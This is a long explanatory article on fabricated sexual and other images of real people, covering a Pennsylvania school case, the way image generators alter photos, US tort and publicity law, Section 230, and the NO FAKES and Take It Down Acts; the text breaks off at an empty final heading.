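# Fabricated images of real people: what law, platform rules and technical protection can each do

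## Fabricated images of real people and the points where they can be stopped

A synthetic depiction is an image, video or audio clip, made or altered by software, that shows a real, identifiable person. If it is realistic enough to pass as authentic, it is a deepfake. The word comes from the username of a Reddit user who in 2017 put celebrities' faces onto actors in pornographic films. People faked photographs long before that, but a convincing fake took skill with editing software. General-purpose image generators and nudification tools (apps, sites or model features that turn an ordinary photo of a person into a nude or sexual one) have removed the need for that skill, and can make a fake from one photograph in a few minutes. Much of the law and engineering on the subject concerns sexual forgeries, which are synthetic depictions of a person nude or in a sexual act without their consent.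 US federal law calls them "digital forgeries".

At Lancaster Country Day School, a private school in Pennsylvania, two 14-year-old boys made about 350 such images in 2023 and 2024, showing at least 59 girls under 18. They took the girls' faces from school photos, yearbooks, Instagram, TikTok and FaceTime chats and merged them with sexual images of adults, according to Scolforo's *Two private school boys get probation for using AI* (2026), an Associated Press report. One mother told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) that someone who did not know the story could have thought the pictures of her daughter were real. In March 2026 the boys admitted 59 felony counts of sexual abuse of children. The judge ordered six months' probation, 60 hours of community service and $12,000 toward the victims' counselling, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *2 Teens in Lancaster Co. Juvenile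 Court Ordered to Serve Probation*.

Thirteen of the girls and 18 parents are now suing the school, the boys, the boys' parents and ten AI companies that the families cannot yet identify. In the complaint, which Bot Mutiny's *Lancaster Country Day School Sued Over AI Deepfake Images of Students* (2026) summarises, the families allege that an anonymous tip reached the school in November 2023, that staff did little more than interview the accused boy, who denied the accusation, and that the image-making continued until at least May 2024. No court has ruled on these allegations. WHP 580's *School Seeks Dismissal of AI Deepfake Lawsuit* (2026) reported that the school has asked for dismissal, arguing that it met its legal duties.

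How common such cases are depends on whom one counts. Researchers led by RMIT University in Melbourne surveyed more than 7,200 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States, and 7 percent reported that since turning 18 someone had made, shared or threatened to release AI-generated intimate images of them, according to Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026). Men reported this more than twice as often as women (10.2 against 3.8 percent), though women reported worse effects. A web search found nearly the opposite pattern. Shultz (2026), in *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, checked the names of 5,872 members of European Union national parliaments against 160 domains known for deepfake pornography and similar material, and got hits for 138 women (one in fourteen) and nine men (one in five hundred). His count is generous because it includes leftover search records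 and pages that only pair a member's biography with a link to a nudification tool. Both results can be right, since the survey also counts threats, and a man blackmailed in private with a fake picture would not turn up on a public website.

### Four kinds of fabricated image, and whether they need a deceived viewer

Sexual forgeries harm people even when nobody is fooled. The detectives who asked the Lancaster girls to pick out their own faces knew that the pictures were fake, and so did everyone in the courtroom, where the girls described anxiety attacks, changes of school and a fear that the images would surface again. The public seems to agree. Kugler and Pace (2021), in *Deepfake Privacy*, surveyed a representative sample of US adults about deepfake videos. Respondents judged the pornographic ones extremely harmful and overwhelmingly wanted criminal penalties for their makers. Labelling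 a pornographic video as fictional did not make it seem less wrong to them, although the label made a substantial difference for non-pornographic deepfakes.

Philosophers have tried to explain what makes these images wrong, if not deception. In 2020 Carl Öhman devised the test case of a pornographic deepfake that its maker can never share and its subject can never discover. Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at Face Value*, argues that the maker still wrongs the subject by taking over her authority to decide what others do with her likeness, much as a trespasser wrongs an owner without breaking anything. Benn (2025), in *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*, reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that anyone who uses a person's likeness or photograph to make pornography needs that person's consent. The opposing view is that a private deepfake is a sexual fantasy made with better tools, and Kirkpatrick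 concedes that he cannot persuade readers who hold it. A legislature that accepts Kirkpatrick's argument has a reason to punish the making of a sexual forgery, while one that rejects it will probably punish only publication.

Political fakes mostly work by deception, but a warning doesn't prevent all of the damage. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*, ran three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants, who watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or a moral transgression and then answered questions about that person's guilt. Some first read a warning that the video was fake, but most of them still relied on what they had seen, including people who said they believed the warning. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that the framing of the task might account for the effect. Participants asked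 about guilt just after watching a confession may simply have answered about the video.

A larger experiment had a similar result. In 2021 the communication researcher Michael Hameleers and his team showed more than 3,000 adults either a real speech or a doctored one, with Nancy Pelosi as the speaker in the United States and the Christian Democrat Sybrand Buma in the Netherlands. Viewers found the doctored speeches much less believable, yet thought worse of the politicians afterwards. A fact-check further lowered belief in the clips but did not improve the politicians' reputations. Most of the damage had gone by the end of the week, according to Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*. The clips had visible glitches and used voice actors, so fakes made with a current generator might do more harm. Still, a single fake that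 viewers already doubt seems to do a politician only small, temporary harm. A plausible fake that appears a day or two before a vote is more dangerous.

Fraud depends on deception. A scammer who uses a cloned voice to beg a grandmother for bail money gets nothing if she knows the voice is a clone. The fraud harms both the person who pays and the person whose voice or face was copied. Commercial use can do harm without deceiving anyone. An advertiser who openly uses a computer-made double of an actress without her consent deprives her of a fee and the chance to refuse. Most US states recognise some right of publicity, a right to control the commercial use of one's name, likeness or voice, which covers that loss.

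Satire depends on viewers getting the joke, so a label does it little harm unless it is large enough to spoil the picture. The problem arises when someone copies the clip without its label. Kirkpatrick, writing about deepfakes made for teaching, blames the person who circulates the unlabelled copy, and the same reasoning seems to apply to satire. An image can also fall under several of these headings. A nude picture of a minister may be at once a sexual forgery, an attack on her politics and, in its maker's opinion, a joke.

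### The path of one image

One of the Lancaster pictures probably began as a photograph on Instagram, where the boys found most of their material. The only remedy at this stage is protection applied in advance, such as immunization, which makes a near-invisible change to a photograph so that image generators fail to edit it or learn from it. The girl would have had to immunize her photograph before posting it, and the school would have had to treat its photographs before printing the yearbook.

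The next point is the image model and the prompt. The complaint does not identify the tools the boys used, but a typical generator edits a photo in four steps. First, an encoder, a neural network trained for compression, turns the photo into a much smaller grid of numbers called the latent. In the first versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely copied open model, 786,432 colour values become 16,384 numbers. The program then mixes the latent z₀ with random noise ε, giving z = √a · z₀ + √(1 − a) · ε, where a lies between 0 and 1. Most of the photo survives when a is near 1, and hardly any of it does when a is near 0. Next, a second network, trained to estimate the noise in such a mixture, removes it a little at a time. The text prompt steers each estimate, so the resulting picture fits both the words and whatever remains of the original. Finally, a decoder turns the cleaned latent back into pixels.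 A user can also confine the change to one region, for example by keeping the face and regenerating only the clothing. (Some newer editors start from pure noise and use the encoded photo as a reference throughout.) The software has no information about the body under a person's clothes, so it generates one that resembles bodies in its training images. Immunization is meant to disrupt the encoder or the noise-removing network so that the edited image comes out wrong.

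The company that runs the generator can refuse the prompt, but few laws target toolmakers at this stage. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) reviews 63 state laws on intimate deepfakes and finds that only five explicitly target technology companies; the others mostly target the individuals who make, request or spread the images. In May 2026 Minnesota added another law aimed at companies, which forbids the operators of websites and apps to let users nudify a picture. Restricting a model in one product does not restrict it in others. At the turn of 2026, users of the social network X had its chatbot, Grok, undress women and girls in more than 6,700 images an hour. When X limited the chatbot to paying subscribers, journalists found that the same model still worked for free through Grok's website and app.

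Nudification tools also depend on other companies' services. Ding and colleagues sort the technologies behind sexual forgeries into 11 categories, from training datasets through app stores and search engines to payment processors. One audit they cite found that, of 85 nudification websites, 62 used Amazon or Cloudflare for hosting or content delivery and 53 let users sign in with a Google account. Any of these companies could cut a tool off. MrDeepFakes, the best-known website hosting the finished images, shut down in May 2025 after a service provider it did not name withdrew.

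Someone then posts the picture, and other people copy it. In the Lancaster complaint, Discord was one of the services used. A criminal ban on publication applies to the person who posts, while a notice-and-removal rule requires the platform to take content down within a set time after a valid complaint. The federal Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, contains both and gives platforms 48 hours. Hash matching, which compares short digital fingerprints of files, can catch further copies of a known image. Search engines are a weak point. More than a month after the authorities seized one prolific hosting site, Shultz still found 47 of its records through Google.

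Labels and provenance metadata apply at the viewing stage. Provenance metadata is signed information attached to a file that records how the file was made and changed. Both help viewers who might be deceived, so they are more useful against a forged speech than against a forged nude. The last stage is redress, through a prosecution or a lawsuit. The victim does much of the work at this stage, and she may have started earlier by finding and reporting the copies. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) points out that many survivors do not want to report or cannot afford to. Removal also does not slow the supply of new images.

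### The legal terms

A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue. That person usually pays for the case or finds a lawyer willing to share the risk, and may win money or an order to stop. A crime is an offence that the state prosecutes and must prove beyond reasonable doubt. In the United States, each state has its own tort law and criminal code, while federal law applies everywhere and prevails where it conflicts with state law. In the Lancaster case, Pennsylvania prosecuted the boys under state law, and the families are suing in federal court for ordinary negligence and under a federal law for child victims of certain sexual offences. According to the complaint, the minimum damages under the federal claim are $150,000 for each defendant who broke the relevant statutes.

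Section 230, a 1996 U.S. federal law, protects online services from most liability for what their users post. A victim can sue the person who uploaded a forgery but usually not the site that carried it. The protection does not cover federal crimes or intellectual property claims, and it applies only to material that someone else provided. A suit against a toolmaker would therefore raise a serious question about whether a picture generated by the company's own model counts as someone else's material.

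Under the First Amendment, courts generally apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict speech because of its content. To survive, a law must serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means, and most laws fail this test. Some categories of speech, including defamation, fraud and sexual images of real children, lack full protection, but speech does not lose protection merely because it is false. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against lying about military medals.

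Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a public official who sues for defamation must also prove "actual malice", and the Court soon extended the rule to other public figures. Actual malice means that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, with or without spite. The maker of a deepfake nearly always knows it is false, so the rule mostly protects people who share the fake believing it is real. The larger obstacle is that defamation requires a false statement of fact, and a fake openly presented as fake may not make one. Kugler and Pace therefore conclude that courts should treat bans on pornographic deepfakes like bans on sharing real intimate images without consent, and leave other deepfakes to defamation law.

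### Where the positions part

Defenders of ordinary tort law argue that existing claims for defamation, invasion of privacy and misuse of a likeness already cover the people responsible, so new restrictions on speech are unnecessary. Those who want dedicated statutes on sexual and election forgeries reply that existing claims are poorly suited to these cases and that most victims cannot afford to bring them. Supporters of removal duties think victims need the image removed more than they need a court judgment. Others would make toolmakers liable, because a few companies can stop what thousands of users would otherwise do. Supporters of labelling argue that it informs viewers without suppressing anything, while supporters of immunizing images say it might prevent forgeries without help from courts or platforms.

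Much of this disagreement depends on two factual questions, whether immunization survives an adaptive attacker (someone who knows that a protection is in use and tries to get round it) and whether legal penalties deter people. If immunization survives, people can protect their own photographs. If it does not, prevention falls to the companies that run the models. On deterrence, Shultz found no lower exposure among parliamentarians in countries with deepfake laws, which he reads as a failure of enforcement. That is weak evidence either way, since several of the laws are very new and a website in one country can target politicians in another. The Lancaster boys were 14, and by the families' account they kept making images for months after somebody reported them.

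## The case for relying on ordinary tort law

Supporters of relying on ordinary tort law argue that American courts already hear claims for the injuries that harmful fakes cause. A fake may damage its subject's reputation, misrepresent her, use her face to sell something, cause her severe distress or copy somebody's photograph. David Greene of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, made this argument in 2018, a few months after the word "deepfake" appeared. A federal judge in California made a similar point in 2024 when he blocked a state law on election deepfakes.

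On this view, tort law has several advantages over a new statute. It applies after publication, to someone the plaintiff has proved caused harm, so no official gets the power to decide which pictures may appear. It doesn't depend on a definition of "deepfake" that may be outdated in two years. Its constitutional limits are fairly well known, because the Supreme Court has been setting them since 1964, while a new statute on fakes will probably face strict scrutiny. Judges can adjust the rules case by case, based on actual facts, but the rules develop slowly and differ between states.

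### The five claims

The details vary, but a plaintiff usually has to prove the following.

- Defamation: the defendant communicated a false statement of fact about the plaintiff to at least one other person, the statement would harm her reputation, and the defendant was at least negligent about its truth. Public officials and public figures must prove actual malice instead. A picture can count as a statement if viewers would take it as a record of something that happened.
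- False light: the defendant gave wide publicity to something that misrepresents the plaintiff in a way that a reasonable person would find highly offensive, and he knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Her reputation need not suffer. Some states, including Texas and Florida, do not recognise this claim.
- Right of publicity: the defendant used the plaintiff's name, face or voice for his own advantage, usually a commercial one, without her consent, and this injured her.
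- Intentional infliction of emotional distress: the defendant's conduct was extreme and outrageous, he meant to cause distress or was reckless about causing it, and the plaintiff's distress was severe. Insults and everyday cruelty do not qualify.
- Copyright infringement: the plaintiff owns the copyright in a work and the defendant copied original parts of it. The owner of a photograph is normally the person who took it, and an American owner has to register the copyright before suing.

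Suppose Dana Ruiz sits on a town council. Someone copies a portrait of her by a freelance photographer and uses an image generator to show her drinking champagne on a yacht. A yacht charter company puts the picture in an advertisement. A local blogger posts it, joking that he has found the missing road-repair money. Someone else edits the picture so that Ruiz appears naked and uploads it to a pornography site.

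### The advertisement

Ruiz has a good publicity claim against the charter company, which used her face in an advertisement without asking her. Drinking champagne on a yacht is not shameful, so her defamation and false light claims probably fail unless the picture suggests something worse, such as a gift from a company with business before the council. The advertisement is not outrageous enough for a distress claim, and she has no copyright claim because the photographer owns the copyright.

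Damages may be disappointing because courts often measure the loss by the fee the plaintiff could have charged for the use of their image, which is small for someone like a town councillor. California's publicity statute partly addresses this by setting a minimum of $750, adding the defendant's profits and making the losing side pay the winner's legal fees.

A later and harder case concerns Reface, an app that lets users put their own faces on celebrities in film and television clips. Kyland Young, a contestant on the CBS reality show *Big Brother*, appears in its searchable catalogue, and in 2023 he sued its developer, NeoCortext, under the California statute. Clips from the free version carry the watermark "made with reface app", which users can remove by paying $5.99 for a week or $36.99 for life. According to the trial judge's order in FindLaw's *Kyland Young v. NeoCortext, Inc*, Young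 argues that the watermarked clips are teasers for the paid version, which makes him an unpaid model in NeoCortext's advertising.

NeoCortext tried to end the case early under California's anti-SLAPP law, which lets defendants ask a court to strike weak lawsuits aimed at speech. It lost before the trial judge and again in *Kyland Young v. NeoCortext, Inc* (2024), its appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states. NeoCortext argued that it had not knowingly used Young's likeness, but the appeals judges said that a catalogue in which users can search for specific people supports the inference that it had. It also argued that federal copyright law displaced the claim. The judges disagreed because a person's likeness is not a work of authorship, and Young was objecting to the use of his face in advertising, not to the copying of a clip.

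NeoCortext also argued that a face swap transforms the original. Under California's test, this defence depends on whether the celebrity's likeness is raw material for a new work or "the very sum and substance" of the work. The judges thought a jury could reasonably find that the clips did not transform the original enough, since they show Young in the role that made him known.

Supporters of tort law can fairly cite the case as an example of an old claim reaching a new kind of software without new legislation. But the ruling only allowed Young's suit to continue, and it is not binding precedent. The judges also declined to consider a general First Amendment defence, because NeoCortext had not properly raised it in the trial court. The appeal took more than a year, a delay that later plaintiffs should avoid because the Ninth Circuit ended immediate appeals of this type in October 2025 (Haynes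 Boone, *Ninth Circuit Eliminates Right of Immediate Appeal*, 2025).

The Supreme Court has decided only one right-of-publicity case, *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard Broadcasting* (1977). Hugo Zacchini performed as a human cannonball at an Ohio county fair. A television station filmed his whole act, which lasted about 15 seconds, against his wishes and showed it on the evening news. The Court held, five to four, that the First Amendment did not protect the station, because people who can watch the entire act at home have less reason to pay to see it. If a performer can win against a news programme, the argument goes, he should also win against someone who sells a synthetic version of his act. One weakness of this analogy is that the station broadcast an act Zacchini had actually performed, and the majority stressed that it took the whole act, whereas a fake shows a person doing something he never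 did.

### The satirical post

Ruiz will probably lose against the blogger, and supporters of tort law think she should lose. In 1983 *Hustler* magazine printed a mock liquor advertisement in which the evangelist Jerry Falwell supposedly recalled a drunken sexual encounter with his mother in an outhouse. Small print called it a parody. A jury rejected Falwell's defamation claim because no reasonable reader would have taken the advertisement as fact, but awarded him damages for emotional distress.

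In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the award for emotional distress. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that "outrageousness" is too subjective a standard for political debate because jurors could use it to punish opinions they dislike. He also noted that political cartoonists have long set out to wound. A public figure can therefore recover for distress caused by a publication only if it contains a false statement of fact made with actual malice.

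The same reasoning protects the blogger as long as readers understand that Ruiz was never on the yacht. If someone crops out the joke and reposts the picture as evidence of theft, Ruiz has a defamation claim against that person, who knew the picture was a joke, but not against the hundreds of people who then share it in good faith. Her publicity claim against the blogger also fails, because a joke about a councillor's spending is not an advertisement.

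The photographer may have a better case than Ruiz, but it would be a copyright case and would not address the harm to Ruiz. Copyright law allows some unlicensed copying as fair use, and courts are more generous to a parody that mocks the copied work than to one that uses the work to mock something else. The blogger is not commenting on the portrait, which weakens a fair use defence. Still, in a similar case in 2014, the federal appeals court in Chicago sided with a company that had put a photographer's portrait of the mayor of Madison, Wisconsin, on a T-shirt mocking the mayor, partly because the shirt kept little of the photograph except the outline of his face. The defence would be harder if the image generator left most of the portrait intact.

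### The sexual image

If the person who uploaded the naked picture presents it as real, Ruiz has claims for defamation and, in states that recognise it, false light. The picture falsely implies that she posed naked, and whoever edited it knew that. Many states presume that a false accusation of sexual misconduct is harmful, so the plaintiff need not prove a financial loss, although it is debatable whether posing naked counts as misconduct.

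The uploader can weaken both claims by writing "AI-generated" under the picture, since a picture presented as fake may not make a false statement. Ruiz could still sue for emotional distress, and a jury would very likely find the conduct outrageous. But Ruiz holds public office, and *Falwell* requires public officials to show a false statement of fact. A court might refuse to extend *Falwell*, which concerned a printed parody, to realistic pornography, but no Supreme Court decision resolves the question.

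A private person has a better chance than a public figure of winning a claim for emotional distress. The Supreme Court has also limited distress claims by private people, in *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), but only where the speech concerns a public matter, and a fake nude of a teenager or a colleague does not. The plaintiff must still prove severe distress, which usually means describing her symptoms in open court. A false light claim requires that the defendant gave the picture wide publicity. A boy who sends a fake nude of a girl to six friends may not have done that, even though their opinions may matter most to her.

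The publicity claim helps only if the uploader or the site uses Ruiz's face to sell something, such as a subscription. The photographer has a strong copyright claim if the editing kept much of the portrait. He might not want to pay for a lawsuit on her behalf, but he could transfer the copyright to her in writing. People who take their own pictures already own the copyright, so someone whose selfie ends up in a sexual forgery can sue in her own name. But copyright protects the photographer's choices, such as the lighting and the pose, not the face, so a generator that redraws the face at a new angle may copy very little that the law protects.

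On 1 December 2025 a federal jury in Miami awarded $75,000 to the rapper Megan Thee Stallion, whose legal name is Megan Pete, in her suit against the blogger Milagro Cooper, known as Milagro Gramz. The jury found that Cooper had willfully encouraged her followers to watch a pornographic deepfake of Pete, according to Essence. It held Cooper liable for defamation, intentional infliction of emotional distress and promoting an altered sexual depiction, according to Law360's *Fla. Jury Rules In Favor Of Megan Thee Stallion Over Deepfake* (2025).

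Ordinary tort law supplied only a small part of that award. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Verdict Form* (2025) shows that the defamation claim concerned Cooper's accusation that Pete had lied under oath in a criminal trial, not the deepfake. The claim for promoting an altered sexual depiction comes from a Florida statute written for sexual forgeries. Particle.news' *Judge Narrows Megan Thee Stallion’s Trial Win*, which summarises several outlets, puts the statutory claim at $50,000, defamation at $15,000, emotional distress at $8,000 and punitive damages at $2,000. If those figures are right, emotional distress, the ordinary tort that best fits a sexual forgery, brought a famous plaintiff $8,000 and perhaps a share of the punitive damages.

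### Suing the platform

The websites that carried the pictures are easier to find than the uploaders and have more money, so Ruiz might prefer to sue them. Section 230 blocks her defamation, false light and distress claims against them. Its exception for "any law pertaining to intellectual property" lets the photographer's copyright claim proceed, although copyright law has its own protection for services that remove infringing material when the owner complains. Federal courts disagree about whether the exception also covers a state right of publicity.

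In *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007), the Ninth Circuit read Section 230's intellectual property exception as covering only federal intellectual property law. Perfect 10, which published an adult magazine and held its models' publicity rights, had sued a web host and a payment processor that served sites it alleged had posted its pictures without permission. The court reasoned that state laws differ greatly in what they protect and that a website is visible in every state at once. A broader reading would therefore subject every service to 50 sets of rules, a burden Congress had wanted to spare the young internet.

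The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, took the opposite view in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021). Karen Hepp, a Philadelphia television presenter, found that online advertisements for dating services and erectile dysfunction treatments were using a security-camera photograph of her in a convenience store. One of the dating advertisements ran on Facebook. The court voted two to one to let her publicity claim against Facebook proceed. The majority reasoned that the neighbouring exceptions specify federal or state law where Congress meant only one of them, while this one covers "any law". It described its holding as narrow and did not decide whether every state's publicity right qualifies. Hepp's claims against Reddit and the image host Imgur failed because neither company had a close enough connection to Pennsylvania for a court there to hear the case.

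*Hepp* is probably the better reading of the statute's text, but *CCBill* rests on the more practical concern. For now, Ruiz's chances against a platform depend on where she sues, and many of the largest platforms are based in California, where *CCBill* applies. Even a win under *Hepp* would help mainly with the advertisement, because the right of publicity usually requires a commercial use.

### Finding the maker and collecting the money

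Ruiz can identify the charter company from its advertisement. The person who uploaded the naked picture used a false name, so she has to sue "John Doe" and ask the judge for permission to send subpoenas. The first goes to the pornography site for the uploader's email address and IP address, the number that identifies his internet connection. A site in another country can often ignore it. The second goes to the internet provider for the name of the customer who was using that IP address. Providers keep such records for a limited time, and if the uploader used a virtual private network, which hides the connection, the second subpoena may not identify him.

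Courts deliberately slow the process because companies and politicians also sue anonymous critics just to learn who they are. Many states follow some version of *Dendrite International v. Doe*, a 2001 New Jersey decision. The plaintiff must try to notify the anonymous speaker, identify the exact statements, produce evidence for each element of the claim, and persuade the judge that the strength of the case outweighs the speaker's right to anonymity. Ruiz could meet this test for the sexual image and would probably fail it against an anonymous satirist, which is the result supporters of tort law want. But she would have to wait weeks while the sexual image stayed online.

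Cost is another obstacle, because a lawyer who works for a third of the winnings has little reason to take a case worth $8,000. Essence reported that Pete's legal fees could exceed $1 million. According to Complex, the judge ordered Cooper to cover the fees for the deepfake part of the case, but that too depended on the Florida statute, since the loser rarely has to pay the winner's fees in an ordinary tort case. Complex also reported that the judge refused Pete an injunction, a court order that would have restricted Cooper's future conduct.

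Small procedural errors can also be costly. The day after the verdict, the judge cut Pete's award to $59,000 because she had not sent the written notice that Florida requires before a defamation suit against the media, according to Local 10's *Miami jury finds Milagro Gramz liable for defaming Megan Thee Stallion* (2025). Pete's lawyer had suggested at least $30 million to the jury. The judge did not restore the full $75,000 until 29 May 2026, according to AllHipHop's *Federal Judge Reinstates Megan Thee Stallion’s Defamation Claim Against Milagro Gramz* (2026). Cooper appealed and said that paying during the appeal would be a major financial burden, according to TMZ's *Megan Thee Stallion's Court Rival Says She Can't Afford to Pay $75K* (2026). The judge refused to let her delay payment, according to Weso's *Milagro Gramz’s Request To Delay Paying $75K Judgment To Megan Thee Stallion* (2026).

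Many makers of sexual forgeries have less money than Cooper, and some are children. Home insurance usually excludes deliberate wrongs. Pennsylvania law makes parents pay for a child's deliberate injuries without proof that the parents were at fault, but only up to $2,500 for one series of acts, however many people the child hurt. To recover more from the parents, the plaintiff has to show that they were at fault. This helps explain why the Lancaster families are also suing the school and ten unnamed AI companies. However, bankruptcy does not cancel a debt for a willful and malicious injury, so a victim who wins a judgment against a 19-year-old can still collect it once he earns a salary.

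Supporters of tort law can reply that these are problems with the remedies. A legislature could guarantee minimum damages and lawyers' fees, and make it quicker to identify an uploader, without restricting speech beyond what tort law already covers.

### New likeness rights

The NO FAKES Act, a bill now before the US Senate, would supply most of those remedies and go further. It would give every individual a federal intellectual property right to control digital replicas of their voice and likeness, as Donaldson (2026) of the law firm Holland & Knight explains. Because the right would be federal, Section 230 would not block claims based on it, even under the *CCBill* reading.

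The U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), a revised text from Senators Chris Coons and Marsha Blackburn, defines a digital replica as a newly created, highly realistic, computer-generated representation that is readily identifiable as a particular person. People could license the right to their digital replica but not sell it during their lifetime. A licence would have to be in writing, describe the intended uses and last no more than ten years. A child's licence would be limited to five years and need court approval. After death the right would pass to the heirs for ten years, and they could renew it until seventy years after the death if they kept using it.

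The bill would affect Ruiz's three cases differently. The charter company would owe her at least $25,000, or her actual losses plus its profits if that came to more. The blogger could rely on an exclusion for genuine satire, parody and commentary, and news reports and documentaries have similar exclusions. None of these applies to a replica that depicts sexually explicit conduct. (The bill borrows its definition of that term from federal child pornography law, which covers sexual acts and the "lascivious" display of genitals, so a topless picture might fall outside it.) Labelling a picture as computer-made is no defence, so the uploader of the naked picture could no longer escape liability by admitting that it is fake, and he would owe at least $5,000. The court would have to award Ruiz reasonable lawyers' fees if she won, while a defendant who won would get them only if she had sued in bad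 faith.

Ruiz could also identify the uploader faster. She would give a court clerk a copy of her complaint to the website, a draft subpoena and a sworn statement of her purpose, and the clerk would issue the subpoena. She would not first have to produce evidence for a judge, as *Dendrite* requires. A politician could use the same process just as quickly to find out who is mocking him. The bill's main safeguard is a penalty of at least $25,000 for anyone who knowingly misrepresents a picture as an unauthorised replica.

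The platform rules depart furthest from tort law, since they would operate without a court finding. After a valid complaint, a service would have to remove the replica as soon as technologically and practically feasible. Sites that mainly host users' uploads would also have to remove later copies with the same digital fingerprint. A service that had made no good-faith effort to comply could owe up to $750,000 per work. The person who posted the picture could object, but only with a notarised signature, contact details and consent to be sued in federal court. The service could then choose to restore the picture after waiting at least 14 days. An anonymous satirist would therefore have to identify himself to object, and even if the service restored the picture, it might do so only after the election the picture was about.

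The revised NO FAKES Act would also preempt future state laws on digital replicas, according to Sen. Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*. A single federal rule would be simpler for platforms, but it would end much of the state-by-state adjustment that supporters of tort law value.

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by a unanimous voice vote on 18 June 2026. On 30 September Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, single-handedly blocked it on the Senate floor, reopening a long dispute with Blackburn over how to regulate AI, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). If it does not pass both chambers before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. In the meantime, state publicity laws remain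 available (Manatt, *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*, 2026).

Denmark's government proposed a simpler right in 2025, as an amendment to copyright law. The draft forbids publicly sharing a realistic digital imitation of a person's appearance, voice or movements without that person's consent. It protects everyone, famous or not, until 50 years after death, and the plaintiff does not have to prove deception, commercial use or severe distress. Satire and parody are exempt unless the imitation is misinformation that seriously endangers other people's rights or interests. The draft creates no new crime, but the person imitated could demand removal and claim compensation under the ordinary Danish rules on damages.

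Copyright law is an odd place for this right because a face is not a creative work. Using it is practical, though, because platforms already have staff and forms for copyright complaints, and European Union law exposes a host to liability if it knows about illegal content and leaves it up. The Danish government drafted the amendment to take effect on 31 March 2026. It would apply only in Denmark, so a woman in Copenhagen whose face appeared on a site run from another continent would still have to find the operator and persuade a foreign court to act.

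## The case for a specific crime and civil claim for sexual forgeries

Supporters of a dedicated law on sexual forgeries object to what a victim has to prove in an ordinary tort case. An "AI-generated" caption weakens the defamation and false light claims of Dana Ruiz, the imaginary councillor, but it does very little to help her, because strangers still see her depicted naked without her consent. Supporters argue that the wrong is the missing consent, whether or not the picture fools anyone, and that a statute should punish that wrong directly.

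Congress accepted part of this argument in 2022, when it let people sue anyone who discloses an intimate image of them without their consent. But it wrote that law with real images in mind and did not create a federal crime covering fakes until 2025.

### The federal crime

President Trump signed the Take It Down Act on 19 May 2025. Under the U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), it is a crime to use an online service to knowingly publish a digital forgery of an identifiable adult if

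- she did not consent to the publication;
- she had not voluntarily exposed what it depicts in a public or commercial setting;
- what it depicts is not a matter of public concern; and
- the publisher intended to harm her, or the publication did harm her, for example psychologically, financially or in her reputation.

A digital forgery is an intimate picture or video, made or altered by technical means, that a reasonable person viewing it as a whole could not distinguish from an authentic one. "Intimate" has the same meaning as in the 2022 law, which covers exposed genitals, pubic areas, anuses and adult female nipples, as well as sexual acts. A fake that puts a woman in a bikini, a common request to Grok in the weeks around New Year 2026, falls outside the definition, as does a crude collage. The Act does not settle whether a picture with a visible watermark reading "fake" is still indistinguishable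 from a real one. The requirement that a forgery be indistinguishable from an authentic image fits a law against deception better than one based on consent.

The victim must be identifiable by her face, her likeness or some other feature, such as a birthmark. Most sexual forgeries also use somebody else's body, and *Everything You Need to Know About the Take It Down Act*, a guide from C.A. Goldberg, a law firm that represents victims, raises the question of whether the Act protects that person too. The Act's wording probably protects her only if she is recognisable herself, for instance by a tattoo.

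The word "knowingly" comes just before "publish", and Congress defined neither word. A prosecutor clearly has to prove that the defendant knew he was publishing the picture. It is less clear whether he must also have known that it was fake or that the woman had not agreed. The Supreme Court usually reads such words as applying to every fact that separates a crime from innocent behaviour. If courts do the same here, someone who reposts a forgery honestly believing it is commercial pornography has a defence.

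Consent must be affirmative, conscious and voluntary, and free of force, fraud and coercion. Agreeing to the making of a picture is not agreeing to its publication, so a woman who lets her boyfriend generate a fake nude of her has not agreed to let him post it. The condition about voluntary exposure makes sense for a real photograph taken on a nudist beach, but it fits a fabricated image poorly because nobody can have exposed a scene that never happened. A defendant might argue that a pornographic performer has already exposed her body commercially, but the better reading is probably that she has not exposed what this particular picture shows.

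The Act does not define "public concern" either. A court would very likely see that Ruiz's spending is a public matter and her body is not. A July 2025 episode of *South Park*, in which a realistic fake of President Trump walks naked through a desert, is a harder example. It was political satire, so it should be exempt, but a less famous satirist might be indicted before a court confirmed that.

When the victim is under 18, the prosecutor must prove that the publisher intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse or gratify someone's sexual desire. The prosecutor does not have to prove harm, lack of consent or the absence of public concern. The offence excludes images that already count as child pornography, because older laws punish those far more heavily. It therefore mainly covers nude pictures of children that are not sexual enough for those laws.

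The maximum sentence for publishing a forgery is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor. Threatening to publish a forgery carries up to 18 months if the victim is an adult and 30 months if the victim is a minor, while threatening to publish a real image carries the same maximum as publishing it. A convicted publisher must also pay restitution and forfeit any profits and the equipment used. The Act exempts police work, court filings, medical uses and good-faith reports of abuse, so a mother who forwards a picture to a detective does not violate it.

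### What the Act leaves out

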